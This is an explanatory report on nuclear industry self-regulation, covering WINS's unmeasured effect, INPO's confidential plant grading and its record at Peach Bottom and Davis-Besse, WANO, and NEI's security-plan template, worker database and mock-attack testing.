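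The Zambian draft regulations that drew on WINS's guides could have wider effects, because they would also cover sites whose managers have never heard of WINS. WINS may have had a similar influence in Nigeria, where an official at the atomic energy commission said his certification had earned him a place on a committee drafting a security policy template for all of the country's existing and future nuclear facilities. But rules improve security only if operators follow them, and neither country's official described any change at a site.

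The nearest thing to an independent evaluation of WINS seems to be a consulting firm's review of the Canadian government programme that funds it, carried out for the foreign ministry. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program* (2025) concluded that the programme was raising skills and awareness and helping countries to prevent, detect and respond to threats. The consultants conducted around 100 interviews and examined up to ten projects in each of four fields, but they spoke to the intended beneficiaries of only a few projects.

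WINS's grant of C$4.8 million was less than 3% of what the programme spent on nuclear and radiological security over six years, so WINS could have done much better or much worse than the programme as a whole. The consultants also acknowledged that it is "difficult to prove" a programme has prevented harm.

### How to measure the effect

Thefts and attacks are too rare for their number to show whether WINS has improved security. A badly guarded site may go for decades without either, and its managers will look as successful as those of a well-guarded one. A useful study would need to measure something that happens more often.

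Exercises are the obvious way to measure security. Assessors could record whether a mock intruder reached the radioactive material, how long the guards took to notice and whether an employee managed to carry a dummy source out. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021), a review focused on ordinary organisations, found no agreement on which measures are most informative, so it would be sensible to use several.

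Simply comparing sites that have certified managers with sites that do not would be misleading, because well-run companies are probably more likely to send their managers on courses and would do better in the exercises anyway. WINS could avoid this problem with the scholarships it already gives out. It could invite a large group of sites to apply, choose half by lottery and offer the others places two years later. Assessors who did not know which sites had won would test every site before the courses and again before the second group started.

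The comparison should include every site that won the lottery, even if some of its managers dropped out or failed. Excluding those sites would leave the ones with the most diligent managers, which would make the course look better than it is.

If 60% of sites without certified managers would pass an exercise, and certification raised this to 80%, such a study would need about 80 sites in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the effect were smaller. Few countries have that many nuclear sites, but some have enough hospitals and factories with radioactive sources, and the Academy has a module for the people who look after those sources. A regulator could run the exercises and publish only the average results.

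The courses would cost WINS little extra. One year's scholarships could train four managers at each of the 80 winning sites. The exercises would cost much more, and a donor would have to pay for them or persuade a regulator to use exercises it already runs.

As a simpler step in the meantime, WINS could pick 50 people at random from those who report a change, ask each for evidence that involves no secrets, such as a new organisation chart or a training record, and publish how many could provide it. In the 2015/16 survey, members suggested that WINS develop ways to evaluate its impact. WINS promised to take this up in the Academy, but the report that followed in 2017 was mainly about Academy graduates' careers.

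## How does INPO police reactor safety, and does it work?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates every nuclear power station in the United States, gives each a confidential grade and takes the results to the chief executive of the company that runs it. Its effects are easier to measure than those of WINS, because reactors shut down unexpectedly far more often than thieves break into nuclear sites. US reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began work, and INPO very probably contributed to the improvement. But the regulator tightened oversight at the same time, and the available studies cannot separate the two effects.

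### From an accident to an inspectorate

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 partly melted a reactor core and cost billions of dollars in damage, cleanup and lawsuits. A presidential commission called for higher standards, better training and more sharing of experience between plants. Utilities founded INPO later that year.

In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes INPO's success partly to one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. No law required utilities to join, and membership is still formally voluntary. But by the end of 1980 every US utility running or building a reactor had joined, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell's *Learning by Accident?* (1996).

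INPO had over 400 staff and a yearly budget of $44 million in 1985, according to David and colleagues. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview with the executive who leads its work with utilities. WINS, which works worldwide, has 17 staff. Members' dues fund INPO, and utility chief executives sit on its board. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power.

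### How INPO judges a plant

INPO's evaluation teams include its own staff and experienced people from other utilities, who give advice and bring ideas back to their own utilities. About 13,000 of these utility experts had taken part by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. At that time, a team visited each plant about every two years.

INPO's field notes from Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania, illustrate the method. They became available because Austin (1988), president of the company that ran the station, sent them to the regulator. The evaluators worked from written objectives, one of which was that managers should monitor what happens at the station to improve it. They watched people at work, recorded a finding wherever the station fell short and added a recommendation. In 1985 they found that managers spent too little time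 observing and coaching their staff. They also noted a related finding from the year before, so the company could see that it had not solved the problem.

The team presents its findings at an exit meeting with the chief executive. At Peach Bottom, INPO's president asked to discuss the overall grade privately afterwards. Grades run from 1, for excellent plants, to 5, which INPO called "marginal" in the 1980s.

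INPO does not publish the grades, but other chief executives learn who has done well. INPO (1999) told the US Senate that at its annual conference in November 1998 it had honoured 31 plants with the top grade, the most up to then. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that every member takes part in the conference. A chief executive whose plant is not on the list therefore sits among colleagues who can see that it is missing.

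Grades also affect what a company pays for insurance, even though they are not made public. Nuclear utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company they own together, which considers INPO's grade when it sets premiums and decides what to cover. In 1984 NEIL required Peach Bottom's owner to let it see every INPO evaluation as a condition of insurance.

A plant with a poor grade gets extra visits and an earlier evaluation. If its managers still do not respond, INPO can go to the company's board. Wallace says this pressure has led companies to replace executives and shut plants. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close a plant, or delay opening one, until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

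INPO has since added continuous monitoring to its visits. Plants send it data on equipment, power output and mishaps, and INPO places each plant in one of four categories based on how much attention the plant needs. In January 2026, just under 70% of plants were in the category needing the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. The monitoring should help INPO notice a decline between visits, if the decline affects something the plant reports.

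### Training and lessons from other plants

INPO also accredits the programmes in which utilities train operators and maintenance staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, requires suitable training but relies on INPO's process to check it, so a company that left INPO would have to find another way to satisfy the regulator. The NRC reviews INPO's process every year. For each accreditation decision, INPO draws five people from a larger accrediting board, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Accreditation lasts six years.

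Training improved quickly after Three Mile Island. Operators can practise for emergencies on full-scale simulators of a control room. US utilities had 12 of these in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The number of training staff rose eightfold in the decade after the accident, while the number of operating plants rose by two-thirds. The NRC was also demanding better training, so INPO was not the only cause.

INPO's other regular task is to learn from mishaps. Utilities report them to INPO, which looks for patterns and sends every plant an account with recommendations. It now uses AI to label incoming reports by subject. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* explains that the NRC circulates warnings too, but INPO also collects solutions that have worked at one plant and shares them with others.

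Warnings help only if plants act on them. In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had already happened at other plants, but the company that ran Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them. INPO's president went to Philadelphia to complain to the company's two most senior executives.

### Why companies put up with it

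In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees describes INPO as "communitarian" regulation, in which companies use peer pressure to hold one another to shared standards. They do this because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, which is why the title calls them hostages of each other.

Nunn later made the same argument for WINS. Free-riding is a problem for the argument with INPO as well as with WINS. A company has reason to want INPO to inspect other companies, but it would gain most by escaping inspection itself.

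It was hard for a US nuclear company to refuse to take part. INPO had only 26 member companies in 2015, so everyone would have noticed a refusal, and the company would have had to explain itself to NEIL and the NRC. Members also had little to lose by sharing information, because most utilities served their own regions and rarely competed. Ellis adds that they used essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. He doubts that industries without these advantages could copy INPO, though several, including oil and gas, have considered it.

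Even so, Wallace recalls that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more authority and demanded more accountability from members. Fear of another accident had brought companies into INPO, but their leaders still had to decide to let it criticise them.

Companies also profit from running their plants well. Place estimates that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of INPO's advice on avoiding breakdowns and mistakes therefore pays for itself, while physical security improvements such as stronger fences seldom do.

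### Why WANO is weaker

WANO, INPO's worldwide counterpart, has fewer ways to make its members comply. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, WANO moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews companies' head offices.

WANO began giving chief executives a confidential numerical grade only after Fukushima, three decades after INPO was founded. EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) quotes Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, as saying he would like chief executives to discuss these grades with one another, which was evidently not yet routine.

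Prozesky also acknowledged complaints that WANO's regional centres did not deliver its programmes consistently. All members had to report mishaps, but WANO still occasionally found "silent" units that reported none in a year. It is more likely that the managers of these units were not reporting mishaps than that there were none to report.

WANO depends on INPO for some of its expertise. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, lends staff to other offices and has been helping it introduce continuous monitoring. WANO also has to keep companies working together when their governments are in conflict. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to the one in Paris. No single regulator can support WANO everywhere the way the NRC supports INPO in the United States.

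### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO recognised that Peach Bottom was badly run more than two years before the NRC closed the station, but could not get Philadelphia Electric to change. The fullest account is a letter that Zack Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning. But he attached INPO's notes and letters from the time, and Austin accepted that the company's response had been inadequate.

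In December 1984 INPO found that the station's performance was declining and told the chief executive that supervisors throughout the station were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. Managers there believed that head office might overrule them if they were strict. INPO returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the station the lowest grade, 5. Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". The company's executives were so defensive when they discussed the results with INPO that Pate sent a special letter about it.

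INPO made a further visit in April 1986 and another full evaluation that October. It saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

The NRC was giving similar warnings, but these did not solve the problem either. In June 1986 it criticised the company's "defensive attitude" and said it was unclear whether anyone was being held accountable. Its most senior official wrote to the chief executive, and in November its chairman met him in private.

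The company did try to make its operators more professional. In late 1986 it hired six engineers from General Electric to join the shifts. The operators resented them, and one crew would not let an engineer into the area around the controls. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' conduct, without success, and then told the NRC.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. Its investigators had confirmed that operators sometimes left the control room area unattended and that others had slept on duty, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). In the order, the NRC called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety", as quoted in Lochbaum's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (2018).

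INPO knew that the shifts were badly supervised, but Pate's letter does not suggest that INPO knew how bad the problem was. Its evaluators had visited the station only five months before the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of visiting inspectors, so even a thorough evaluation can miss what happens on an ordinary night.

INPO had trouble getting the facts even after the shutdown. When Pate asked to see the internal investigation in December 1987, the company's chief operating officer resisted strongly before agreeing. The file was a stack of interview records about seven inches thick, with no written analysis. At least one witness said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. Others described video games and rubber band fights.

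The shutdown gave INPO access to people above the chief executive. In August 1987 Pate briefed the board committee at its request. He warned that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but improvements would not last because head office had not changed. In September INPO lowered the grade to 5 again. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

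Pate's letter of January 1988 was much harsher. He called the shift staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and placed the main responsibility on head office. Operators and managers at the station had lost their jobs, he wrote, but apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable. He wanted every director to have a copy. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned shares in the station and to the heads of the NRC.

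Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then its largest, and smaller fines for 33 of the station's 36 licensed operators. The company decided not to contest its fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December.

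Before the shutdown, INPO sent its warnings to the executives who were a large part of the problem and could ignore them without much consequence. NEIL was entitled to see INPO's evaluations throughout, but whatever it did with them did not change the company. INPO's criticism had more effect once the reactors were earning nothing and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. INPO had the better explanation of what was wrong, but only the NRC had the power to close the station, and it learned about the sleeping operators from the General Electric engineers.

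Twenty years later, in 2007, a guard at Peach Bottom secretly filmed colleagues asleep in the room where armed staff wait to respond to an intruder, and a television station broadcast the recordings. The NRC did not close the plant or fine its owner. Lochbaum, a critic of the industry, thought this was inconsistent with how the NRC had treated the operators. INPO's success with safety would not necessarily have helped, because INPO concentrates on safety and reliability and leaves security to others.

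### Have reactors become safer?

By most measures that the industry and the NRC record, US reactors run far better than they did when INPO began.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns of a typical reactor each year | About 7 (1980s) | None (2010) |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% (1980s) | 91% (2010) |
| Significant events per reactor each year | 2.38 (1985) | 0.04 (1998) |

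Workers' radiation exposure also fell to about a sixth of its former level. The figures for significant events are particularly useful because they come from the NRC's data as well as INPO's experience.

Unplanned shutdowns did fall, though "none" describes a typical reactor, not the whole industry. NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports about 530 in 1985 and a nearly tenfold fall in the average by 2007. With just over 100 reactors, that would still be roughly one shutdown a year for every two reactors.

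Sudden shutdowns matter because they put great stress on equipment, and something else may then fail. Each one also tests the safety systems, which might not work. Annual totals can mislead, because a plant closed for half the year has less time to break down and because shutdowns are more common just after a restart.

David and colleagues corrected for these problems. They studied the 47 larger US plants that entered service before 1976 and divided their histories into 5,349 periods of operation, each ending when the plant stopped. They estimated the risk that a running plant would have an unplanned outage at any given moment. Their model accounted for how long the plant had been running, how long it had previously been shut and how recently it had refuelled. If a plant stopped for planned work, they counted it as having run without trouble up to then.

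| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average period of operation, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 average = 100) | 100 | 80 | 51 |
| Risk at the worst plant | 213 | – | 117 |
| Risk at the best plant | 25 | – | 13 |

The average risk fell by about half, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The risk fell significantly at 27 of the plants and did not rise significantly at any of them over the whole period. It did not fall significantly at either of the Peach Bottom reactors.

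The plants that started out worst improved the most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. This is encouraging, because one bad plant can harm the whole industry. The contrast is smaller in proportional terms. The paper's estimates for individual plants imply that risk typically fell by nearly 60% in the worst group and about 40% in the best. Good plants also have few outages, which makes it harder to detect an improvement.

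Some of the worst plants may have been unlucky in the late 1970s and would have improved anyway. David and colleagues considered this and thought it implausible, because the best plants did not get worse in the same way. Luck also could not have halved the average for all 47 plants. Luck might still explain part of the difference between the best and worst groups.

### How much of this was INPO's work?

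Reactors usually improve with age as their staff learn to run them, so some progress would have happened without INPO. But earlier research found that such learning slows after about ten years. In this study, improvement sped up between the early and late 1980s, when the plants were entering or well into their second decade, so ordinary learning is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Stricter regulation is harder to rule out. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made plants redesign control rooms, increased inspections and demanded more detailed reports. In the late 1980s it closed several plants for years. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. They add that state utility commissions disallowed utilities' operating costs more often. That gave companies another reason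 to run their plants efficiently.

Every US nuclear utility joined INPO and was regulated by the NRC, so no group of plants had only one of the two. David and colleagues therefore concluded that the reforms after Three Mile Island may have played a major role, without dividing the credit between INPO and the NRC. Competition between electricity producers cannot explain much of the fall they found, because the fall ended in 1991 and most states that opened their electricity markets did so later. But competition may have contributed to the progress after 1991.

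In her MIT thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) used a computer simulation to study INPO's effect on nuclear plants. She modelled how information flows between INPO and the industry, and linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the simulated plants had fewer unexpected shutdowns and spent more time at full output when INPO's influence was included.

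The simulation helps explain how INPO might work, but it is weak evidence that INPO does work. A modeller has to assume how much a plant learns from INPO's information, and the simulated benefit depends on that assumption. Comparing the actual records of similar plants with and without INPO would be more convincing, but the United States has no plants without it.

Another of David and colleagues' findings suggests that INPO is at least right to examine how head offices run their plants, which the NRC does not usually do. Their sample had 11 groups of reactors that shared a site and an owner. In ten of these groups, the reactors' performance did not differ significantly, whereas reactors of similar size, age and make sometimes performed very differently under different owners. Management quality is a likely reason, although neighbouring reactors usually also share a design.

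NRC officials think highly of INPO. The NRC's executive director, Michael King, said in March 2026 that INPO had at times noticed a plant's decline before the NRC did, because the plant was still meeting every legal requirement (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh used to work at INPO, so he knows its methods well but is not a neutral judge.

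INPO has probably improved safety, particularly by making senior executives pay attention to badly run plants. The evidence does not show that INPO could have done so without a strong regulator. PNNL, a US government laboratory, attributes the success of the utilities' improvement programme only partly to INPO, and the rise in output to better equipment, maintenance and training.

### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

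On 5 March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks, and the boric acid in it had eaten away the steel. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* explains that the vessel is one of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. The vessel held, but *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the incident the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

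The plant had shown signs of trouble. Workers had to clean deposits off the building's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years without needing to. The owner, FirstEnergy, later said that staff had recognised the individual problems but not what they meant together, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC had also let the plant postpone shutting down to inspect for cracks.

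INPO should have been well placed to help, because such corrosion had already happened twice, in 1987. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. The task force was referring to the industry as a whole, but circulating such experience is one of INPO's main jobs.

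The public cannot see what INPO said about Davis-Besse shortly before 2002, because INPO's reports are confidential and a federal appeals court has allowed the NRC to withhold its copies. The only public indication of INPO's view seems to be from April 1994, when the NRC concluded that its own overall assessment of the plant's safety was essentially the same as INPO's. That was eight years before workers found the hole, so it is not evidence that INPO overlooked the corrosion.

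Two inspectors provide less protection than they seem to if they look at similar things and reach similar conclusions. The NRC noted in 1994 that both organisations examined only a sample of a plant's activities. Their agreement about the rest of the plant would not have helped if neither looked closely at the lid.

The usual statistics would not have revealed the danger either. The corrosion caused no trouble while the reactor was running, and postponing an inspection lets a plant produce more electricity, which counts as good performance. Similarly, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor there that escaped damage had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage of all 47 plants in David and colleagues' study, although it had the same valve flaw that contributed to the accident at the neighboring reactor. Reliability statistics show how smoothly a plant usually runs, but much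 less about hidden faults that have not yet caused a breakdown.

This matters more if the NRC reduces its own checks. In 2026 it was planning fewer inspections, and Nieh justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO's president, Robert Willard, says INPO now shares much more of its view of plants with the NRC than it did 13 years ago. That should make it easier to combine what each knows, but it does not replace inspections that are no longer done.

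### Will the new reactor companies join?

INPO developed among utilities that ran large, similar reactors. Dozens of newer organisations now want to build reactors, many of them small. Most of these organisations have never built one. The US Department of Energy chose nine companies for a pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. By April, only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

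Of the others, Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy thought they might join but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy did not say whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply to Camacho's questions.

Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said that INPO's model would need to be adapted carefully for smaller reactors, and that it was too early to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, he said, Aalo would follow INPO's best practices. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought that newcomers also tended to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits. Some developers also want to protect their designs, so INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with them.

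A company that has only a design on paper can reasonably wait, since much of INPO's work concerns plants that are already running. That argument weakens as a reactor nears completion, because many developers intend to run their own plants and will need trained operators before they start.

Place replied that an accident at any company's reactor would endanger the whole industry, and that working with INPO lowers costs. INPO has invited newcomers to join a committee that advises it on how to adapt, and it has already helped bring a high-temperature gas reactor into operation in China. In April 2026 its supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Place said that these included most of the leading developers, so INPO's position is better than it looks from the nine pilot companies alone.

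But a start-up without a working reactor would lose much less from an accident elsewhere than a utility with several reactors that the government might close in response. An accident at the start-up's first reactor could still harm every established company, so the utilities have more reason to want the start-ups in INPO than the start-ups have to join.

The NRC's training rule could bring in some of the newcomers, because it will apply to those that seek a licence under either of the NRC's two established procedures. INPO has been discussing with them how to adapt accreditation. Reactors in the pilot programme can begin under the Department of Energy's authority instead, and Place said in January 2026 that INPO had not settled its role there. Insurers may have more influence once these companies want to sell electricity, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a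 reactor and how much to charge.

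## What has the nuclear industry organised on security outside WINS?

The industry's most practical security work outside WINS is in the United States, where operators share a template for their security plans and a database of screened workers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires both the plans and the screening, so companies save effort by cooperating. The industry has also supplied the mock attackers who test its guards, which created a conflict of interest, and it is due to take over more of that testing. Internationally, companies have agreed on general pledges but not on how far their responsibility for security extends.

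The American work belongs to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Unlike INPO, NEI lobbies for its members.

### A template and a database

Every US nuclear power station needs a security plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) maintains a template for the plan, NEI 03-12, which also covers guards' training and the response to an attack. NEI told the NRC in 2011 that NRC staff had helped to revise the template. The whole text is protected information, so the public cannot read it.

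Under NRC guidance, reviewers check new plans for deviations from the latest endorsed template, so a company that writes its own version can expect questions. The current template dates from May 2025, a year after NEI submitted a draft, according to the NRC's *Approval for Use of Nuclear Energy Institute 03-12*.

The template saves each company from starting from scratch and lets reviewers compare plans easily. But any gap in it is likely to appear in plans across the country, and a good plan does not show that guards follow it.

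The Personnel Access Data System (PADS) is a database that lets a nuclear plant check whether another plant has already cleared or barred someone. This is useful when a reactor shuts down for maintenance, because the plant then takes on many temporary workers, who may have worked at other plants.

This works only if plants can trust one another's checks. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 03-01* (2014) therefore sets common screening rules, which companies commit to follow when they sign the agreement to use PADS. The NRC endorses these rules in its *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* as an acceptable way to meet its requirements. PADS makes it harder for someone barred from one plant to get into another, and it spares other workers some repeated checks.

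A 2018 dispute showed how much companies depend on PADS. After NextEra Energy left NEI, NEI cut off its access. NextEra's subsidiary Florida Power & Light sued on 2 February, five days before a maintenance shutdown at its St. Lucie plant. Courthouse News reported that the company said it could not screen the extra workers efficiently without PADS and accused NEI of retaliation. A federal judge ruled for NEI, according to *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit*, a news report reposted by the user hamsamich on a forum for nuclear workers.

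NEI can therefore discourage free-riding in a way WINS cannot, by withdrawing a service that companies badly need. The drawback of withdrawing it is that every plant has an interest in other plants screening workers well, whether or not those plants pay their dues.

### Who plays the attacker?

The NRC tests a site's guards with mock attacks, in which a team tries to reach equipment that protects the reactor or its spent fuel. In the 1990s the attackers were police officers or guards, some of them from the plant being tested. The NRC suspended the tests after the attacks of September 2001, then held pilot exercises at 14 plants, which showed that the mock attackers were not always good enough.

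The NRC wanted a better mock attack team for its force-on-force security exercises by October 2004. The industry wanted each company to train its own team, because it feared that a single national team would become more capable than the attackers described in the design basis threat. The commissioners nevertheless chose a single industry team in December 2003, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). The NRC would have had to hire 40 people to build its own team. Its staff also hoped that guards would serve on the industry team for two or three years and then teach colleagues at their own plants what they had learned.

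The official who drew up the options was thinking of INPO and expected NEI to run the team itself, with guards on loan from across the industry. Instead, in June 2004 NEI gave a three-year contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, which already guarded about half of the country's nuclear power stations.

Wackenhut now had to stage mock attacks on sites it was also paid to defend. It had a commercial reason to go easy on its own guards and to embarrass its competitors', and one division could tip off the other. In July the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained to the NRC of a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut guards had already been caught cheating before a mock attack at a government nuclear site, according to CorpWatch's *Conflict of interest may hurt nuke security*, a copy of an NBC report.

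NEI's Stephen Floyd challenged anyone to produce a better team. NEI and Wackenhut pointed out that the government designed and graded the tests. Wackenhut argued that any security company would face the same suspicion. One NRC commissioner thought the old system, in which a plant's own guards played the attackers, had been worse.

He was probably right about the old system, but the NRC had another choice. In June 2003 the Department of Energy had offered in writing to supply a team. The department would probably have used a Wackenhut subsidiary too, but one that guarded no nuclear power stations. The inspector general interviewed three commissioners, who did not recall hearing about the offer, and concluded that staff should have listed it among the options.

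In September 2004 NEI made three promises to the NRC:

- The manager of the mock attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the head of its guarding division.
- The team would include guards from sites that Wackenhut did not protect.
- Nobody would attack the site where they normally worked.

About a third of the team came from other security companies. NEI could check the team's membership, but it had to take the chief executive's word about who reported to whom. The NRC had no power to enforce any of the promises.

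The inspector general's staff watched three exercises and saw no sign of cheating. They judged that NRC inspectors would probably notice if something was wrong, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards. They also heard that an employee on loan to NEI might have told their own company the date of its test in advance. INPO uses such loans to spread expertise, but in security testing they can also let confidential information leak.

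GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found the NRC's security tests much improved, partly because the NRC now planned to test each site every three years instead of every eight. GAO's auditors thought the guards' ability to defend one site was "at best questionable". NRC inspectors stayed there until the company had installed more equipment. The company spent $37 million on security over the next six months and did well enough in a second test.

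GAO also saw lapses that might have given guards advance knowledge of a scenario. Plants chose the controllers, who act as referees, and one plant used volunteers with no security background. NEI had written guidelines and set up a workshop for controllers.

GAO also worried about how the NRC had revised the design basis threat in 2003. NRC staff had dropped certain weapons from it after companies objected that defending against them would cost too much or was the government's job. The NRC said it had changed its mind because of further analysis. GAO thought the process at least looked open to industry influence, and recommended that the staff who assess threats not also collect the industry's views.

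A 2005 US law requires the NRC to hold mock attacks at least every three years and to mitigate conflicts of interest. By 2026 the NRC itself was providing the mock attackers.

### The NRC steps back

In May 2024 the commissioners decided that the NRC would lead one exercise instead of two at each site every three years, and would observe another that the operator ran. This took effect in January 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, and in September 2025 NEI wrote to the NRC about the security programme.

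The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) then suggested further changes. Operators could write the exercise scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and the NRC would stop rating the results as effective or ineffective. But the staff wanted the NRC to lead two exercises per visit again, because a single one may end quickly and test little.

In April, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners accepted the changes to scenarios and results but kept to one NRC-led exercise. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle the NRC would only observe an exercise run by the operator. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) presents this as approval of the staff's recommendations, but the staff had asked for more NRC-led exercises.

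| Period | Who supplies the attackers | Who designs the exercise | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001 | Plants and police forces | NRC | NRC |
| From late 2004 | Wackenhut, hired by NEI | Wackenhut plans attacks on targets the NRC chooses, and the NRC approves them | NRC |
| Current cycle, from 2026 | NRC | NRC, or the operator with NRC approval | NRC |
| Next cycle | Probably the industry | Operator | Operator, with the NRC observing |

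The staff argued that pass-or-fail labels had led to disputes over scenarios and a "win or lose" attitude. Lasers and time-outs can also distort a result. A company that does not fear failing may be more willing to test its weak points, which is also a good argument for confidential peer review. But failing had carried little formal penalty, because the NRC treated it as a finding of very low significance.

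Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the future exercises "akin to a professional wrestling match". In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he accused NEI of pushing for years to replace the NRC's tests with self-inspection, and said the change violated the NRC's congressional mandate. NRC staff had warned that scenarios written by operators could vary in quality and that operators might appear to be designing their own tests.

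Lyman's comparison is harsh, but an operator that runs its own exercise does have a conflict of interest, because it has good reason to choose one its guards will pass. The company that spent $37 million did so after outsiders had designed a hard test and NRC inspectors had refused to leave. NEI has also been preparing a scoring method, similar to one the Department of Energy uses, that would limit how difficult a scenario can be.

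NRC staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for the transition and must look for problems that could arise when the NRC stops providing attackers. If the industry forms a team again, guards on loan from several companies would be better than a contractor that also protects the plants.

### Guards asleep at Peach Bottom

Wackenhut also guarded Peach Bottom, the Pennsylvania station that the NRC had closed in 1987 because operators slept on duty. In March 2007 a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC's inspectors there on behalf of guards who, he said, were afraid to complain. He wrote that exhausted guards were napping and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He suggested watching them covertly, including in the "ready room" where guards wait in case of an attack. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon, the station's owner, about his letter.

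The NRC had been unable to confirm earlier complaints about the guards and decided that this one was not urgent. On 30 April it sent Exelon a summary that left out the radio checks and the suggestion to watch the ready room. NRC inspectors began a routine security inspection at the station the same day but did not look into the letter's claims.

Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team in question. They never visited the ready room and reported that they could not substantiate the allegations. The NRC telephoned the station with a question about radio checks and closed the case in August.

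Meanwhile, a guard called Kerry Beal had filmed ten members of one team asleep or inattentive on four occasions. He told security managers about the recordings in June, and they told him to stop filming, according to Lochbaum. In September a reporter from the television station WCBS told the NRC that he had a video. The NRC held an urgent meeting that day and later sent a special inspection team, which confirmed what the video showed.

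Exelon gave Wackenhut notice within two weeks, as Crane told staff in *Exelon Provides Notice to Wackenhut to Terminate Contract at Peach Bottom* (2007). It found no similar problems at its other sites but took security in-house at all ten, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*. The Washington Examiner's *Peach Bottom whistle-blower fired* (2007) reported that Exelon did not keep Beal, who it said "did not meet the selection criteria".

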